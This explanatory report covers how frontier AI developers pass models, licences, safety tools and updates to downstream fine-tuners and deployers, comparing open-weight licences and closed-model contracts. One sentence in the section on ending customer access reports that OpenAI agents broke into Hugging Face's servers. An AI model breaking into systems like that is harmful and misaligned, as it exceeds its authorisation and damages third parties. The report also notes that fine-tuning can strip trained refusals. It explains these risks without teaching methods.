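# How frontier AI developers license models and supply safety tools to the companies that fine-tune and deploy them

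## What passes from a frontier developer to a downstream developer?

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba are examples. Most AI products come from other companies. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, so a company that wants to sell a legal research tool or a customer-service chatbot usually builds on a model that somebody else trained. Anyone who does this is a downstream developer. Some downstream developers are fine-tuners, who train the model further and so change it. Others are deployers, who put a model into use in a product, changed or not, and plenty of companies are both. (Some writers, including Williams, Schuett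 and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, keep the term for those who modify a model in some way.)

Nobody has a full count of downstream developers. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted over 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote in early 2025, and many of those looked like modified versions of earlier ones. The November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues, cites Hugging Face's August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Many of these uploads may never have reached a user, and the counts leave out companies that rent access to a model and publish nothing.

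### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

These models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training on a vast body of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, until the outputs become useful. After training, anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model.

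The file containing a model's weights can be small. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which is one whose weights the public can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it has 116.8 billion weights, compressed into about 65 gigabytes, which fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training took 2.1 million processor-hours, or roughly 240 years on one chip, while copying the weights takes about as long as downloading a large video game. The biggest open-weight models need far more hardware, but they also cost far less to copy than to train. A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release to the public. Most customers use it through an API, an interface through which their software sends requests to the developer's servers and receives answers.

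Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of data. In the simplest version, the fine-tuner collects sample inputs, writes the output it wants for each, and adjusts the weights again in the same way, so that the model produces outputs more like the samples. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Williams and colleagues cite research that found fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. The result is a derivative model, a term that also covers models made by merging or compressing others. A deployer can also change how a product behaves without changing the weights, by writing instructions for the model or connecting it to a search tool.

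Distillation transfers abilities from one model to another without access to the first model's weights. A developer collects the outputs of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 teacher outputs. The method needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it works on closed models because any output a developer sells can be used as training data, even if the weights stay secret.

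### Safeguards in the model and safeguards around it

GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat window, web access, content checks and other software. Safeguards can be built into the model or into the software around it, and this largely determines what happens to them when a downstream developer receives the model.

A safeguard trained into the model is part of the weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and later trained the model to refuse requests for, among other things, illicit advice. Other safeguards are separate software that runs on a server. A filter checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful content; a filter that is itself an AI model is called a guard model. Account monitoring checks for signs of abuse across a customer's requests. A rate limit caps how many requests a customer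 can make in a given period, which slows down anyone automating an attack or collecting outputs for distillation.

All of these safeguards sometimes fail. Users find phrasings that get past a model's refusals, and attackers get past filters. Refusals trained into a model are part of its weights, so a downstream developer who receives the weights gets them too, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Filters run separately on the frontier developer's server and are not transferred with the weights.

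A company that downloads an open-weight model does not get the developer's own filters and monitoring, but it can keep the refusals trained into the weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow its safety policies by default, and a company that leaves the weights unchanged keeps that training, although OpenAI cannot prevent a company from removing it. Descriptions of open-weight models often blur this distinction. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says of such models that "those safeguards are gone", which is right about the filters and monitoring but too strong about refusals.

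### One company, three routes

Tarnbrook, an invented company, sells hospitals a medical-records assistant that reads a patient's notes, answers a clinician's questions about them and drafts discharge letters. It has good engineers and a few thousand sample letters it has permission to use, but no prospect of training its own model.

**Downloading open weights.** Tarnbrook could start from gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reports that the model nearly matches o3, one of its closed models, on HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations. It also says that gpt-oss is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. Tarnbrook would copy the model to a server inside the hospital and fine-tune it there on the letters, so no patient's notes would leave the building.

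Tarnbrook now holds the weights, like everyone else who downloaded them. It also has to run everything around the model, and OpenAI warns that some companies will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections on its hosted service. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add mitigations or revoke access after release. If OpenAI later finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, Tarnbrook can install the new version or ignore it. Nobody can switch the assistant off from outside. OpenAI could allege a breach of the licence, and Hugging Face could take down the download page, which would stop some new users from getting the model, but the hospital's copy would keep running.

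*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 list of five properties that set downloadable weights apart. Tarnbrook would choose this route for three of them: broader access, easier customisation, and the ability to adapt and run the model locally. The other two are that the developer cannot withdraw access and cannot monitor or moderate use. It's hard to see how a developer could offer the first three without accepting the last two.

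A middle option is for Tarnbrook to rent a cloud company's machines to run the open weights. Alibaba, for instance, charges for hosting its own Qwen models. The host can add filters and close Tarnbrook's account, but Tarnbrook can download the original weights again and move elsewhere.

In **hosted fine-tuning**, Tarnbrook uploads its sample letters, and the developer or a cloud company runs the training. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, explained in a January 2024 policy brief that customers update the model with their own data without directly accessing its parameters. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer names the new model, picks a base model and chooses the region where Google will train and deploy it. Tarnbrook can use the resulting private version of the model but cannot download it.

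The provider can build safeguards into the training process. According to documentation from March 2025, Microsoft screens Azure customers' training data for harmful content, fails the training job if it finds too much, and tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. The categories in Microsoft's sample error message include self-harm and violence. Psychiatric notes and emergency-room records contain many references to both, so a filter designed for other customers might well reject Tarnbrook's data.

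Tarnbrook can order another round of tuning, but only the provider can change the base model or decide how long the tuned version stays available. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public schedule of retirements, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it. From 6 January 2027, active existing customers will also be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. Their tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying base models, as it did in October 2026 with the tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI recommended newer base models as replacements for those, so customers have to redo the adaptation.

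**Calling a closed model unchanged** takes the least work. Tarnbrook's software sends the relevant notes to the frontier developer with an instruction such as "draft a discharge letter" and gets text back. The frontier developer holds the weights and runs the filters and account monitoring. Tarnbrook still has to build its own safeguards around the product, such as controls on which staff can open which records and a rule that a doctor signs every letter.

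The developer can improve the model or repair a safeguard for every customer at once. It can also retire the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It may give less notice if safety or legal compliance requires it. The original GPT-5, released in August 2025, shuts down on 11 December 2026. If Tarnbrook had built on it, the company would have had six months to test a successor on hospital records and switch to it.

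A developer can also end access for a single customer. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because the model runs on a system it oversees. The same control sometimes blocks legitimate users. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The company then used open-weight models to help it investigate.

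### The five parts of the handover

Xu and colleagues define a model's openness as the information, tools and rights that a developer makes available for adaptation. A list of what passes to a downstream developer should also include the model itself, in whatever form the customer gets it, and later updates, because a model that was safe enough at release may turn out to have a flaw.

Legal rights come from a licence or a service contract. An acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, binds the customer only if it is part of that agreement. The agreement also settles who pays when something goes wrong. Open models almost always come "as is", with no warranty, indemnity or promise of support, according to The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). If the assistant omits a drug allergy from a discharge letter, the hospital will turn to Tarnbrook. The hospital may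 not know which model the product uses.

Safety tools include filters and guard models, which the developer either runs itself or offers for download. Information means mainly the model card, a document in which the developer describes a model's abilities, limits, tests and risks, but it also includes technical guides. The three routes compare as follows for Tarnbrook.

| | Downloaded open weights | Hosted fine-tuning | Closed model, unchanged |
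|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rights | Licence to run and usually to change the model | Contract to use a tuned version | Contract to use the model |
| The model | The file of weights | Use of a tuned version that the provider stores | Answers only |
| Safety tools | Whatever Tarnbrook installs and runs | Provider's checks on data and tuned model, plus any filters | Provider's filters and monitoring |
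| Information | Model card, plus what Tarnbrook learns by examining the weights | Documentation and reports of failed checks | Documentation and model card |
| Later updates | Optional; the old copy keeps working | New base models; the tuned version ends with its old base | Provider's changes, on its schedule |

The handover matters for safety because the party that knows the model best often doesn't know how it is used. OpenAI knows what it filtered out of the training data and which attacks its testers tried, while Tarnbrook knows that night-shift doctors sign the letters without reading them. Williams and colleagues point out that a downstream developer with partial knowledge of a model may damage its safeguards without noticing, and that the original developer cannot foresee every modification. Even a careful company can do this damage, because fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can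 weaken a model's refusals, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Keeping the model closed only partly narrows the gap. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the open-weight developer Z.AI, note that even providers who monitor their own service have a narrow view of what customers do with it. A closed provider would see the text of Tarnbrook's letters but not how doctors handle them on the ward, and Tarnbrook would have less chance to examine the model than if it held the weights. It is hard to say how much harm this has caused. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from downstream modifications "surprisingly scarce" in 2025, and suggested that this might be partly because it is difficult to trace an injury to a particular change in a model.

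## What do the licences on downloadable weights allow and require?

Tarnbrook needs the developer's permission to change a downloaded model and sell the result to hospitals. A licence gives that permission and sets its conditions. A court might not enforce every condition, but a company that sells to hospitals will normally try to meet them all, because the hospitals' lawyers will ask whether it has.

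Licences on weights fall into three broad types. Permissive licences, which developers mostly adopted from open-source software, allow almost any use. Responsible-AI licences also allow almost any use, but prohibit a list of harmful ones. Custom licences, which many developers write for their own models, can include forbidden uses, branding rules and separate deals for large companies.

### Permissive licences

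The MIT licence is a few sentences long. Its standard wording, which Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) reproduces, lets anyone with a copy "deal in the Software without restriction", including changing, publishing and selling it. The standard licence's only condition is that each copy keep the copyright notice and the permission text. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, trace the licence's popularity to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which switched from a custom licence to MIT with its R1 model. Many developers, mostly Chinese, then adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 in 2025.

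Apache 2.0 is longer and expressly grants patent rights, which a licensee loses if it sues over patents in the licensed material. Anyone who passes the material on must also state what they changed. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, so Tarnbrook could fine-tune that model, charge hospitals for it and keep its own version secret, without paying or informing OpenAI.

MIT and Apache 2.0 were written for software, but a model release also contains weights, documentation and sometimes data, and different legal rights may cover each of them. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, released the OpenMDW licence in 2025 to cover the whole package. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains that a publisher therefore no longer needs separate licences for the parts. Version 1.1, set out in Dolan's *For Approval* (2026), grants rights under copyright, patent, database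 and trade secret law, and its only condition on redistribution is to keep the licence and the existing notices. It also puts no restriction on outputs, which MIT and Apache 2.0 do not explicitly address. NVIDIA has adopted version 1.1 for 19 models, and the smaller American developers Arcee AI and Poolside use it too.

Under version 1.1 of the OpenMDW licence, a licensee who sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses all rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first. A publisher that believes a developer trained a model on its books without permission therefore has to choose between suing over the model and using it. Version 1.0 applied this rule only to patent claims.

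In August 2026 Dolan submitted OpenMDW 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Chestek (2026), a participant in the review, objected in *For Approval* that a release might include someone else's MIT-licensed software package. She reads OpenMDW as placing its own terms on that package too, including the one about lawsuits. Dolan had argued that the licence does not affect anything shipped alongside the model. They disagree about what counts as part of the model's materials and what is only shipped with them.

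The MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW licences do not list forbidden uses. A licence that did could not qualify as open source, because the Open Source Definition prohibits discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. This rules out bans on military use (a field) and special rules for rich companies (a group). A fine-tuner who removes a model's refusals therefore does not breach a permissive licence, though they may still break the law.

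### Responsible-AI licences

In August 2022 two research groups released licences meant to keep broad permissions while ruling out harmful uses. BigScience (2022), an international project that had built a language model called BLOOM, adapted that model's licence into a general one called Open RAIL-M (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License). CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, followed four days later. The licences grant permissions similar to those in open-source licences, but an attachment lists prohibited uses. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include the same restrictions.

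The restrictions are meant to apply even to people who have never dealt with the original developer. If Tarnbrook fine-tuned such a model and gave a copy to a hospital, the hospital would also have to accept the restrictions. Meta and Google later included similar lists of forbidden uses in custom licences.

### Custom licences

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) covers the Llama 4 models, and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover the open-weight Gemma models released before Gemma 4. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, released the weights of Kimi K3 under its own licence. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, did the same with its M3 model that year. All four licences let a downstream developer fine-tune the model but differ on nearly everything else.

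| | Llama 4 | Older Gemma models | Kimi K3 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Use, copy, change and distribute, free of charge | Use, copy, change and distribute | Use, copy, change, distribute, sublicense and sell, free of charge | Free for non-commercial use; conditions on commercial use |
| Commercial trigger | More than 700 million monthly users: licence from Meta | None | Hosts with revenue above $20 million a year: separate agreement | Products earning above $20 million a year: written authorisation; others: one-time notice |
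| Forbidden uses | Long list in an acceptable use policy | List in a prohibited use policy | Illegal uses only | Five categories, including any military purpose |
| Naming duty | "Built with Llama" | None | "Kimi K3" on products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million a month | "Built with MiniMax M3" on all commercial products |
| Training other models | Allowed; a model made available needs a name starting with "Llama" | Allowed; models distilled to perform like Gemma fall under the terms | No specific rule | No specific rule |
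| Passing terms on | Copy of the licence | Copy of the terms, plus use restrictions in an enforceable contract | Copyright and permission notice | Copyright and permission notice |
| Ending or restricting use | Meta may terminate for breach; licensee must delete | Google may terminate for breach or restrict use remotely; licensee must delete, derivatives included | No termination clause | No termination clause |

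A company whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta can refuse. A company that reaches 700 million users later needs no new permission for Llama 4, so the clause affects only a few companies that were already very large. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same clause.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which is part of the licence, forbids uses that include terrorism, malware, fraud, weapons development, unlicensed medical practice and the collection of health data without a legal right to it. Meta also does not license multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals or companies based in the European Union. End users there may still use products that contain these models. If Tarnbrook had its head office in Dublin, it could not build on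 such a model, but a Dublin hospital could buy a product that a London company had built on one.

Rules on training other models matter because of distillation. Meta's Llama 3 licence forbade licensees to use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Mitchell (2024) compared the two licences line by line in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* and showed that Meta dropped the ban in July 2024. A branding rule replaced it. Suppose Tarnbrook has Llama 4 write 5,000 practice letters and then trains another developer's model on them. If Tarnbrook makes that model available to others, the model's name must begin with "Llama", even if it contains none of Meta's weights.

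Google's older terms go further, counting a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma as a "Model Derivative", which is subject to all the conditions on Gemma. Tarnbrook would have to write Google's use restrictions into its contracts with hospitals. If it broke the terms and Google terminated the agreement, it would have to delete the distilled model along with its copies of Gemma. Google also reserves a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It might be able to enforce this where it or a cooperative cloud company runs the model, but it is hard to see how it would restrict a copy on a hospital's own server.

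Moonshot's K3 licence has no comparable rule about outputs and does not define "derivative works". The licence for the previous model, Kimi K2, required large companies to display the model's name if it "is used for" their products. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) asked whether cleaning a data set with Kimi, and then training one's own model on it, would count. The K3 licence keeps the phrase, so the question still applies.

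Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026 under its newest custom terms, the Muse Model License. The model has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at any one time (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, developers may run and fine-tune the model, build products on it without an upfront fee and distil smaller models from it. A business that, together with its affiliates, has taken in more than $20 million over the past 12 months must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before offering access to the model, or "derivative outputs", through an API or a model-as-a-service product.

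### The model-as-a-service clause

Anyone with a model's weights and enough machines can sell access to it, so a cloud company that paid nothing for the training can compete with the developer's own API and may be able to charge less. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $15 per million output tokens. The model-as-a-service clause in its licence requires larger competitors to reach an agreement with Moonshot before they sell access to the model. A company must answer four questions to find out whether the clause applies.

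1. Does the company, or any affiliate, give third parties access to a language model? Access can mean running the model to get answers or fine-tuning it, for example through an API. It counts if it gives the third party "meaningful control" over the inputs, parameters or training data.
2. Is the service one that Moonshot leaves out of this definition? There are two: end-user products in which the model works solely within specific features or surrounding software, and the mere relaying of requests to models that others host.
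3. Have the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months? All revenue counts, whether or not it has anything to do with AI.
4. Does an exemption cover the company's own use of Kimi K3? Internal use is exempt if it makes neither the model, nor its outputs, nor its underlying capabilities available to third parties. So is use through Moonshot's official products or its certified partners.

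A company covered by the clause must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses Kimi K3, or any derivative, for any commercial purpose. The definition covers access to any language model, so, read literally, a large cloud company that hosts only other developers' models would need an agreement to use Kimi K3 in its own customer-service software. The licence sets no price for the agreement and does not oblige Moonshot to offer one.

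The technology blog Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, still counted seven providers on the day of the release on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to competing hosts. Most of them charged the same prices as Moonshot. The agreements may fix the price, or the hosts may have copied it. OpenRouter itself appears to do the kind of relaying that Moonshot leaves out of its definition.

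Three cases show where the lines fall.

Suppose first that a hospital group runs Kimi K3 on its own machines so that staff can search and summarise notes. The group does not sell access to models, so it needs no agreement with Moonshot, however large its revenue. Its use also seems to be internal. But if staff start using the model to draft discharge letters, the exemption for internal use no longer applies on a strict reading, because the letters go to patients and family doctors, who are third parties. The service clause still would not apply, but the naming duty might. If the hospital charges for care, and the service that uses the model brings in more than $20 million a month, the hospital would have to display "Kimi K3" prominently on that service's user interface.

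The second case, Tarnbrook, is a start-up that embeds the model in a product. Clinicians type their own questions into the assistant, which gives them some control over the inputs, but they can use the model only to ask about records and draft letters. The product therefore appears to fall within the exclusion for embedded features. If so, Tarnbrook could grow well past $20 million a year without an agreement. That would change if it opened an API through which a hospital's programmers could send the tuned model any request, or if a big cloud company that sells access to models bought Tarnbrook, because affiliates count. Under Meta's terms, the answer is less clear once Tarnbrook passes $20 million. Its software might deliver finished letters to the hospital's records system through an API, and somebody would have to decide whether those letters are "derivative outputs".

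The third company is a host with $30 million in annual revenue that sells fine-tuning. Its customers supply the training data and so control it, and fine-tuning counts as access, so the host must sign an agreement with Moonshot before its first sale, even if $29 million of its revenue comes from hosting ordinary websites. It would have to notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before offering Muse Spark Open. MiniMax counts only the revenue of products that use its model, so a host earning $1 million from fine-tuning M3 would only have to send an email and display the name. The host would need no separate deal for Llama 4, but it would have to supply a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama". An Apache 2.0 model would carry no commercial conditions.

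### Clauses that protect revenue and clauses that protect people

The model-as-a-service clause protects the developer's income, the naming requirements protect its brand, and the clauses about lawsuits protect it from claims. The Llama 4 licence also requires the licensee to cover any claim that a third party brings against Meta over the licensee's use. The lists of forbidden uses protect other people, as does Meta's requirement that licensees "appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their systems.

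Nearly every number in these licences is in a clause that protects the developer's business. These thresholds are set in users or dollars, so an accountant can check whether a company has crossed them. The clauses that protect people use vaguer terms, such as "harmful", "misleading" and "appropriately". Some vagueness is unavoidable, since nobody could write a sensible numerical limit on helping terrorists, and a broad ban lets a developer object to abuses it did not foresee. But vague terms also leave honest companies unsure what they may do. For example, Meta forbids uses of Llama 4 in the "operation of critical infrastructure" that put people at risk of death or injury, and many governments class hospitals as critical infrastructure. Drafting a discharge letter probably doesn't count as operating a hospital, but it is unclear whether suggesting which patients can go home does.

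The revenue clauses are also imprecise. "Meaningful control" is a matter of judgement, and Moonshot does not define "affiliates", although their revenue can determine whether a company has to sign.

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 under terms that match the MIT licence almost word for word, with one added condition. A model-as-a-service business whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over 12 months must pass a security review by Z.AI before any commercial use. Z.AI decides what the review covers, within reason. The analysis *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian IT company noze, concludes that the licence works like MIT for anyone but the largest cloud companies. Only companies the size of Amazon or Microsoft must pass the review, which is odd for a safety measure. The model is much better than its predecessor at exploiting software flaws,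 and a small host with no security team can offer it to anybody without a review. Brand and Lambert add that the English text leaves "affiliates" undefined, whereas the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines.

A branding clause can incidentally help customers learn which model is inside a product they have bought. A hospital that does not know this may miss a warning about the model. If Tarnbrook used Llama 4 or MiniMax M3, it would have to name the model on its website, in the product or in the documentation from its first sale. The Indian Express points out that Moonshot's naming rule also requires companies that usually hide the underlying model to disclose it. But that rule starts at 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, so it would not require Tarnbrook to name the model to its customers.

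### Movement in both directions

In 2026 some developers loosened their terms while others tightened them. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, after releasing earlier Gemma models under its own terms, which restricted use and gave it a right to terminate. Meta released Muse Glimmer under the same licence in August, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. In *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026), Amanda Brock, the head of the open-source organisation OpenUK, called this a marked change from Llama, but said the model was not fully open source because Meta had released only the weights, not the training data or code.

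Moonshot, by contrast, has made its licence terms stricter. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added sentence, which imposed the naming duty on very large products. A year later it added the model-as-a-service clause for Kimi K3 and, as Willison notes, described the model as "open weight" rather than open source. Z.AI used the unmodified MIT licence up to GLM-5.2, then added the security review.

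On 8 September 2026 Brand and Lambert described this as a split between Western developers, who were adopting open licences, and leading Chinese ones, who were becoming more restrictive. Five weeks later Meta released Muse Spark Open with a $20 million threshold like Moonshot's. A model's commercial value now seems to explain its licence terms better than its developer's nationality does. Meta released Muse Glimmer on open terms but put a revenue clause on its most capable open-weight model. Z.AI likewise kept the plain MIT licence for GLM-5.3-Flash, which has less than half as many weights as GLM-5.3 and by 2 September had been downloaded more than four times as often. There are exceptions, since DeepSeek still lets any host sell its models without a revenue limit, and NVIDIA released a 550-billion-weight Nemotron model under OpenMDW. NVIDIA earns its money from chips, so it gains when other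 companies run large models.

These changes matter less to most fine-tuners than headlines suggest. Neither Moonshot's clause nor Z.AI's would require Tarnbrook to sign anything. The clauses affect it indirectly, by changing how many hosts it can rent from and what those hosts charge.

### Safety fixes, safeguards and updates

No licence described here obliges the developer to fix a flaw found after release, such as a way to make the model give dangerous medical advice. The licences for Llama 4, Gemma, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, like MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW, provide the model "as is". Google's older terms allow it to update Gemma "from time to time" but do not require it to. Meta gives addresses for reporting bugs and risky outputs from Llama 4, but it does not promise to act on the reports or to warn other licensees. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter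 Open-Weight AI Model* reports that Muse Spark Open received extra safety training before release, to make it harder to misuse when it runs without outside guardrails. Such training does not fix flaws found after the model is downloaded.

A developer that wants to warn its licensees might not know who they are. Every company that uses MiniMax's M3 commercially has to email MiniMax at least once, so MiniMax should end up with a contact address for each of them. It could use these addresses to send safety warnings, but the licence does not require it to.

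Fine-tuners also have few duties. Meta comes closest to requiring them to keep safeguards, because the Llama 4 policy forbids any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". A company that deliberately trains the refusals out of Llama 4 breaks the licence. The word "intentionally" means the rule does not cover accidental damage, such as refusals weakened by ordinary fine-tuning. Companies must disclose "known dangers", but Meta does not require them to test the model after fine-tuning, and a company that never tests its model will know of fewer dangers.

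The 2022 CreativeML licence, one of the responsible-AI licences, is stricter about updates than the custom licences. It requires users of Stable Diffusion to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. The licences for Llama 4, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 and the current text of the older Gemma terms contain no such duty. Meeting it would be harder for a fine-tuner than for someone who runs the original weights, because the fine-tuner would have to redo the tuning and tests on each new version.

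## On what terms can customers adapt and deploy closed models?

Companies rent closed models under a service contract. OpenAI and Anthropic can each change their standard contract on 30 days' notice, whereas a company that downloads a model usually keeps its original licence terms. Most changes to OpenAI's contract don't apply to order forms that both sides have already signed, so a large customer with a negotiated deal has more protection than a start-up that accepted the standard terms online.

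### Three standard contracts

The clauses in the table's OpenAI column come mainly from the May 2025 text of OpenAI's Services Agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that OpenAI reissued the agreement effective 1 January 2026, and its summary of the new version lists similar grounds for suspension. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from June 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to them by late October 2026. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) have changed since publication, but ConductAtlas found the bans on clinical use and competing models still in place in May 2026.

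| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for the customer's own users | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but not for under-18s |
| Medical use | US patient data only after signing a healthcare addendum; not intended for diagnosis or treatment | No specific clause in the main terms | No use in clinical practice |
| Deployer's duties | Answer for its users' conduct; judge whether outputs suit the purpose | Judge outputs and the need for human review; tell users to check facts; answer questions about its use | Lower the safety settings only where necessary; Google may review the change |
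| Competing models | No use of outputs to develop them, with two exceptions | No use of the service to build competing products or models | No use of the service to develop them |
| Training on paying customers' data | Only with consent | Only with consent | No |
| Grounds for suspension | Law, breach, "Security Emergency" | Law, breach, risk to the service, higher costs, loss of a supplier | On Google's cloud platform: severe, repeated or unresolved abuse |
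| Price rises | 14 days after posting | 30 days | 30 days |

Google's ban on clinical use would probably rule out Tarnbrook's assistant, which answers doctors' questions about their patients. OpenAI would accept Tarnbrook as a customer but puts most of the legal risk on it. Customers indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their applications, so if a patient sued OpenAI over a letter drafted in Tarnbrook's product, Tarnbrook would have to cover OpenAI's costs. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about the data customers supply and about uses that break its rules.

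OpenAI also gives customers a financial reason to keep safeguards on. Under its *Service terms* (2026), the company defends API customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, but customers lose that protection if they disabled or ignored relevant filtering or safety features. The protection covers only intellectual property claims, so it would not cover a claim from a patient harmed by a bad letter the model wrote.

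All three companies forbid customers to use their services to build competing models, which gives them legal grounds to act against distillation. OpenAI makes two exceptions. Customers may build models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they do not distribute or sell them, and they may use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. Suppose Tarnbrook has an OpenAI model write 5,000 practice letters and trains its own small model on them. OpenAI's agreement does not define "compete", but OpenAI sells a product called ChatGPT for Healthcare, so a model that drafts medical letters might well count as competing, and the ban widens each time OpenAI enters a new market.

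Anthropic's wording is broader, since it covers competing products as well as competing models. The strictest version is in Google's terms for customers who run its AI on their own hardware. These customers may not use a model's output to replace a Google model, "directly or indirectly". A customer that used saved Gemini answers to help it switch to another supplier's model could breach that clause.

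OpenAI can suspend a customer in a "Security Emergency", which includes any use that could reasonably create liability for OpenAI. It promises to make reasonable efforts to warn the customer, keep the suspension narrow and restore access. It can also ask a customer to cut off a single user, and will do so itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. Anthropic can suspend a customer on two grounds unrelated to the customer's behaviour, which are a material rise in the cost of providing the service and a supplier's withdrawal of something Anthropic needs. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses a suspension causes, and it can end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice.

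Governments can also interrupt access to a model. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) reports that a US export-control directive suspended access to two Claude models worldwide on 12 June 2026. Tarnbrook could not have prevented the suspension through good conduct, and would have needed a second model ready.

### Buying through a cloud company

Many customers get closed models through a cloud company they already use. Amazon hosts Claude on its Bedrock platform, and Google hosts it on the platform formerly called Vertex AI. The customer pays the cloud company at Anthropic's rates and must follow both companies' policies. In 2024, customers on Google's platform also signed a contract directly with Anthropic (Anthropic, 2024), and the current terms still treat them as Anthropic's customers.

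The main difference is who can see the data. According to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the technology that connects Claude to these platforms gives Anthropic no access to customers' inputs or outputs. This helps a hospital that wants to limit how many companies handle its notes, but Anthropic cannot check those inputs and outputs for misuse.

Anthropic can designate any model it chooses a "Covered Model". It may then retain and review that model's inputs and outputs, even when the customer uses it through Amazon or Google and despite any earlier promise to retain nothing. A hospital that chose Bedrock for privacy would therefore have to check each model's status before moving to it. Anthropic also runs optional programmes that open certain models or capabilities only to approved customers, and it can end a customer's access to them separately.

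Google's monitoring on its own cloud depends on how the customer pays. When its systems flag a prompt, authorised Google employees may read it and ask the customer to explain. In 2025 Google exempted customers with invoiced accounts from this logging. These are probably its larger customers, so a start-up paying by credit card may be monitored more closely than a company sending far more requests.

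A cloud company may also pass on some developers' rules and not others. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* applies Anthropic's usage policy to the Claude models that Databricks sells, but lists no developer policy for the OpenAI and Gemini models. Customers still have to follow Databricks' own contract.

Preview restrictions and retirement dates also vary by model and platform. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* limit previews to testing unless Google agrees otherwise, but exempt some models, including Gemini 3 Pro, when customers use them on its cloud platform. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on Azure, retired standard versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. It began upgrading customers automatically on 9 March. OpenAI will keep two versions of GPT-4o on its own API until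 14 January 2027.

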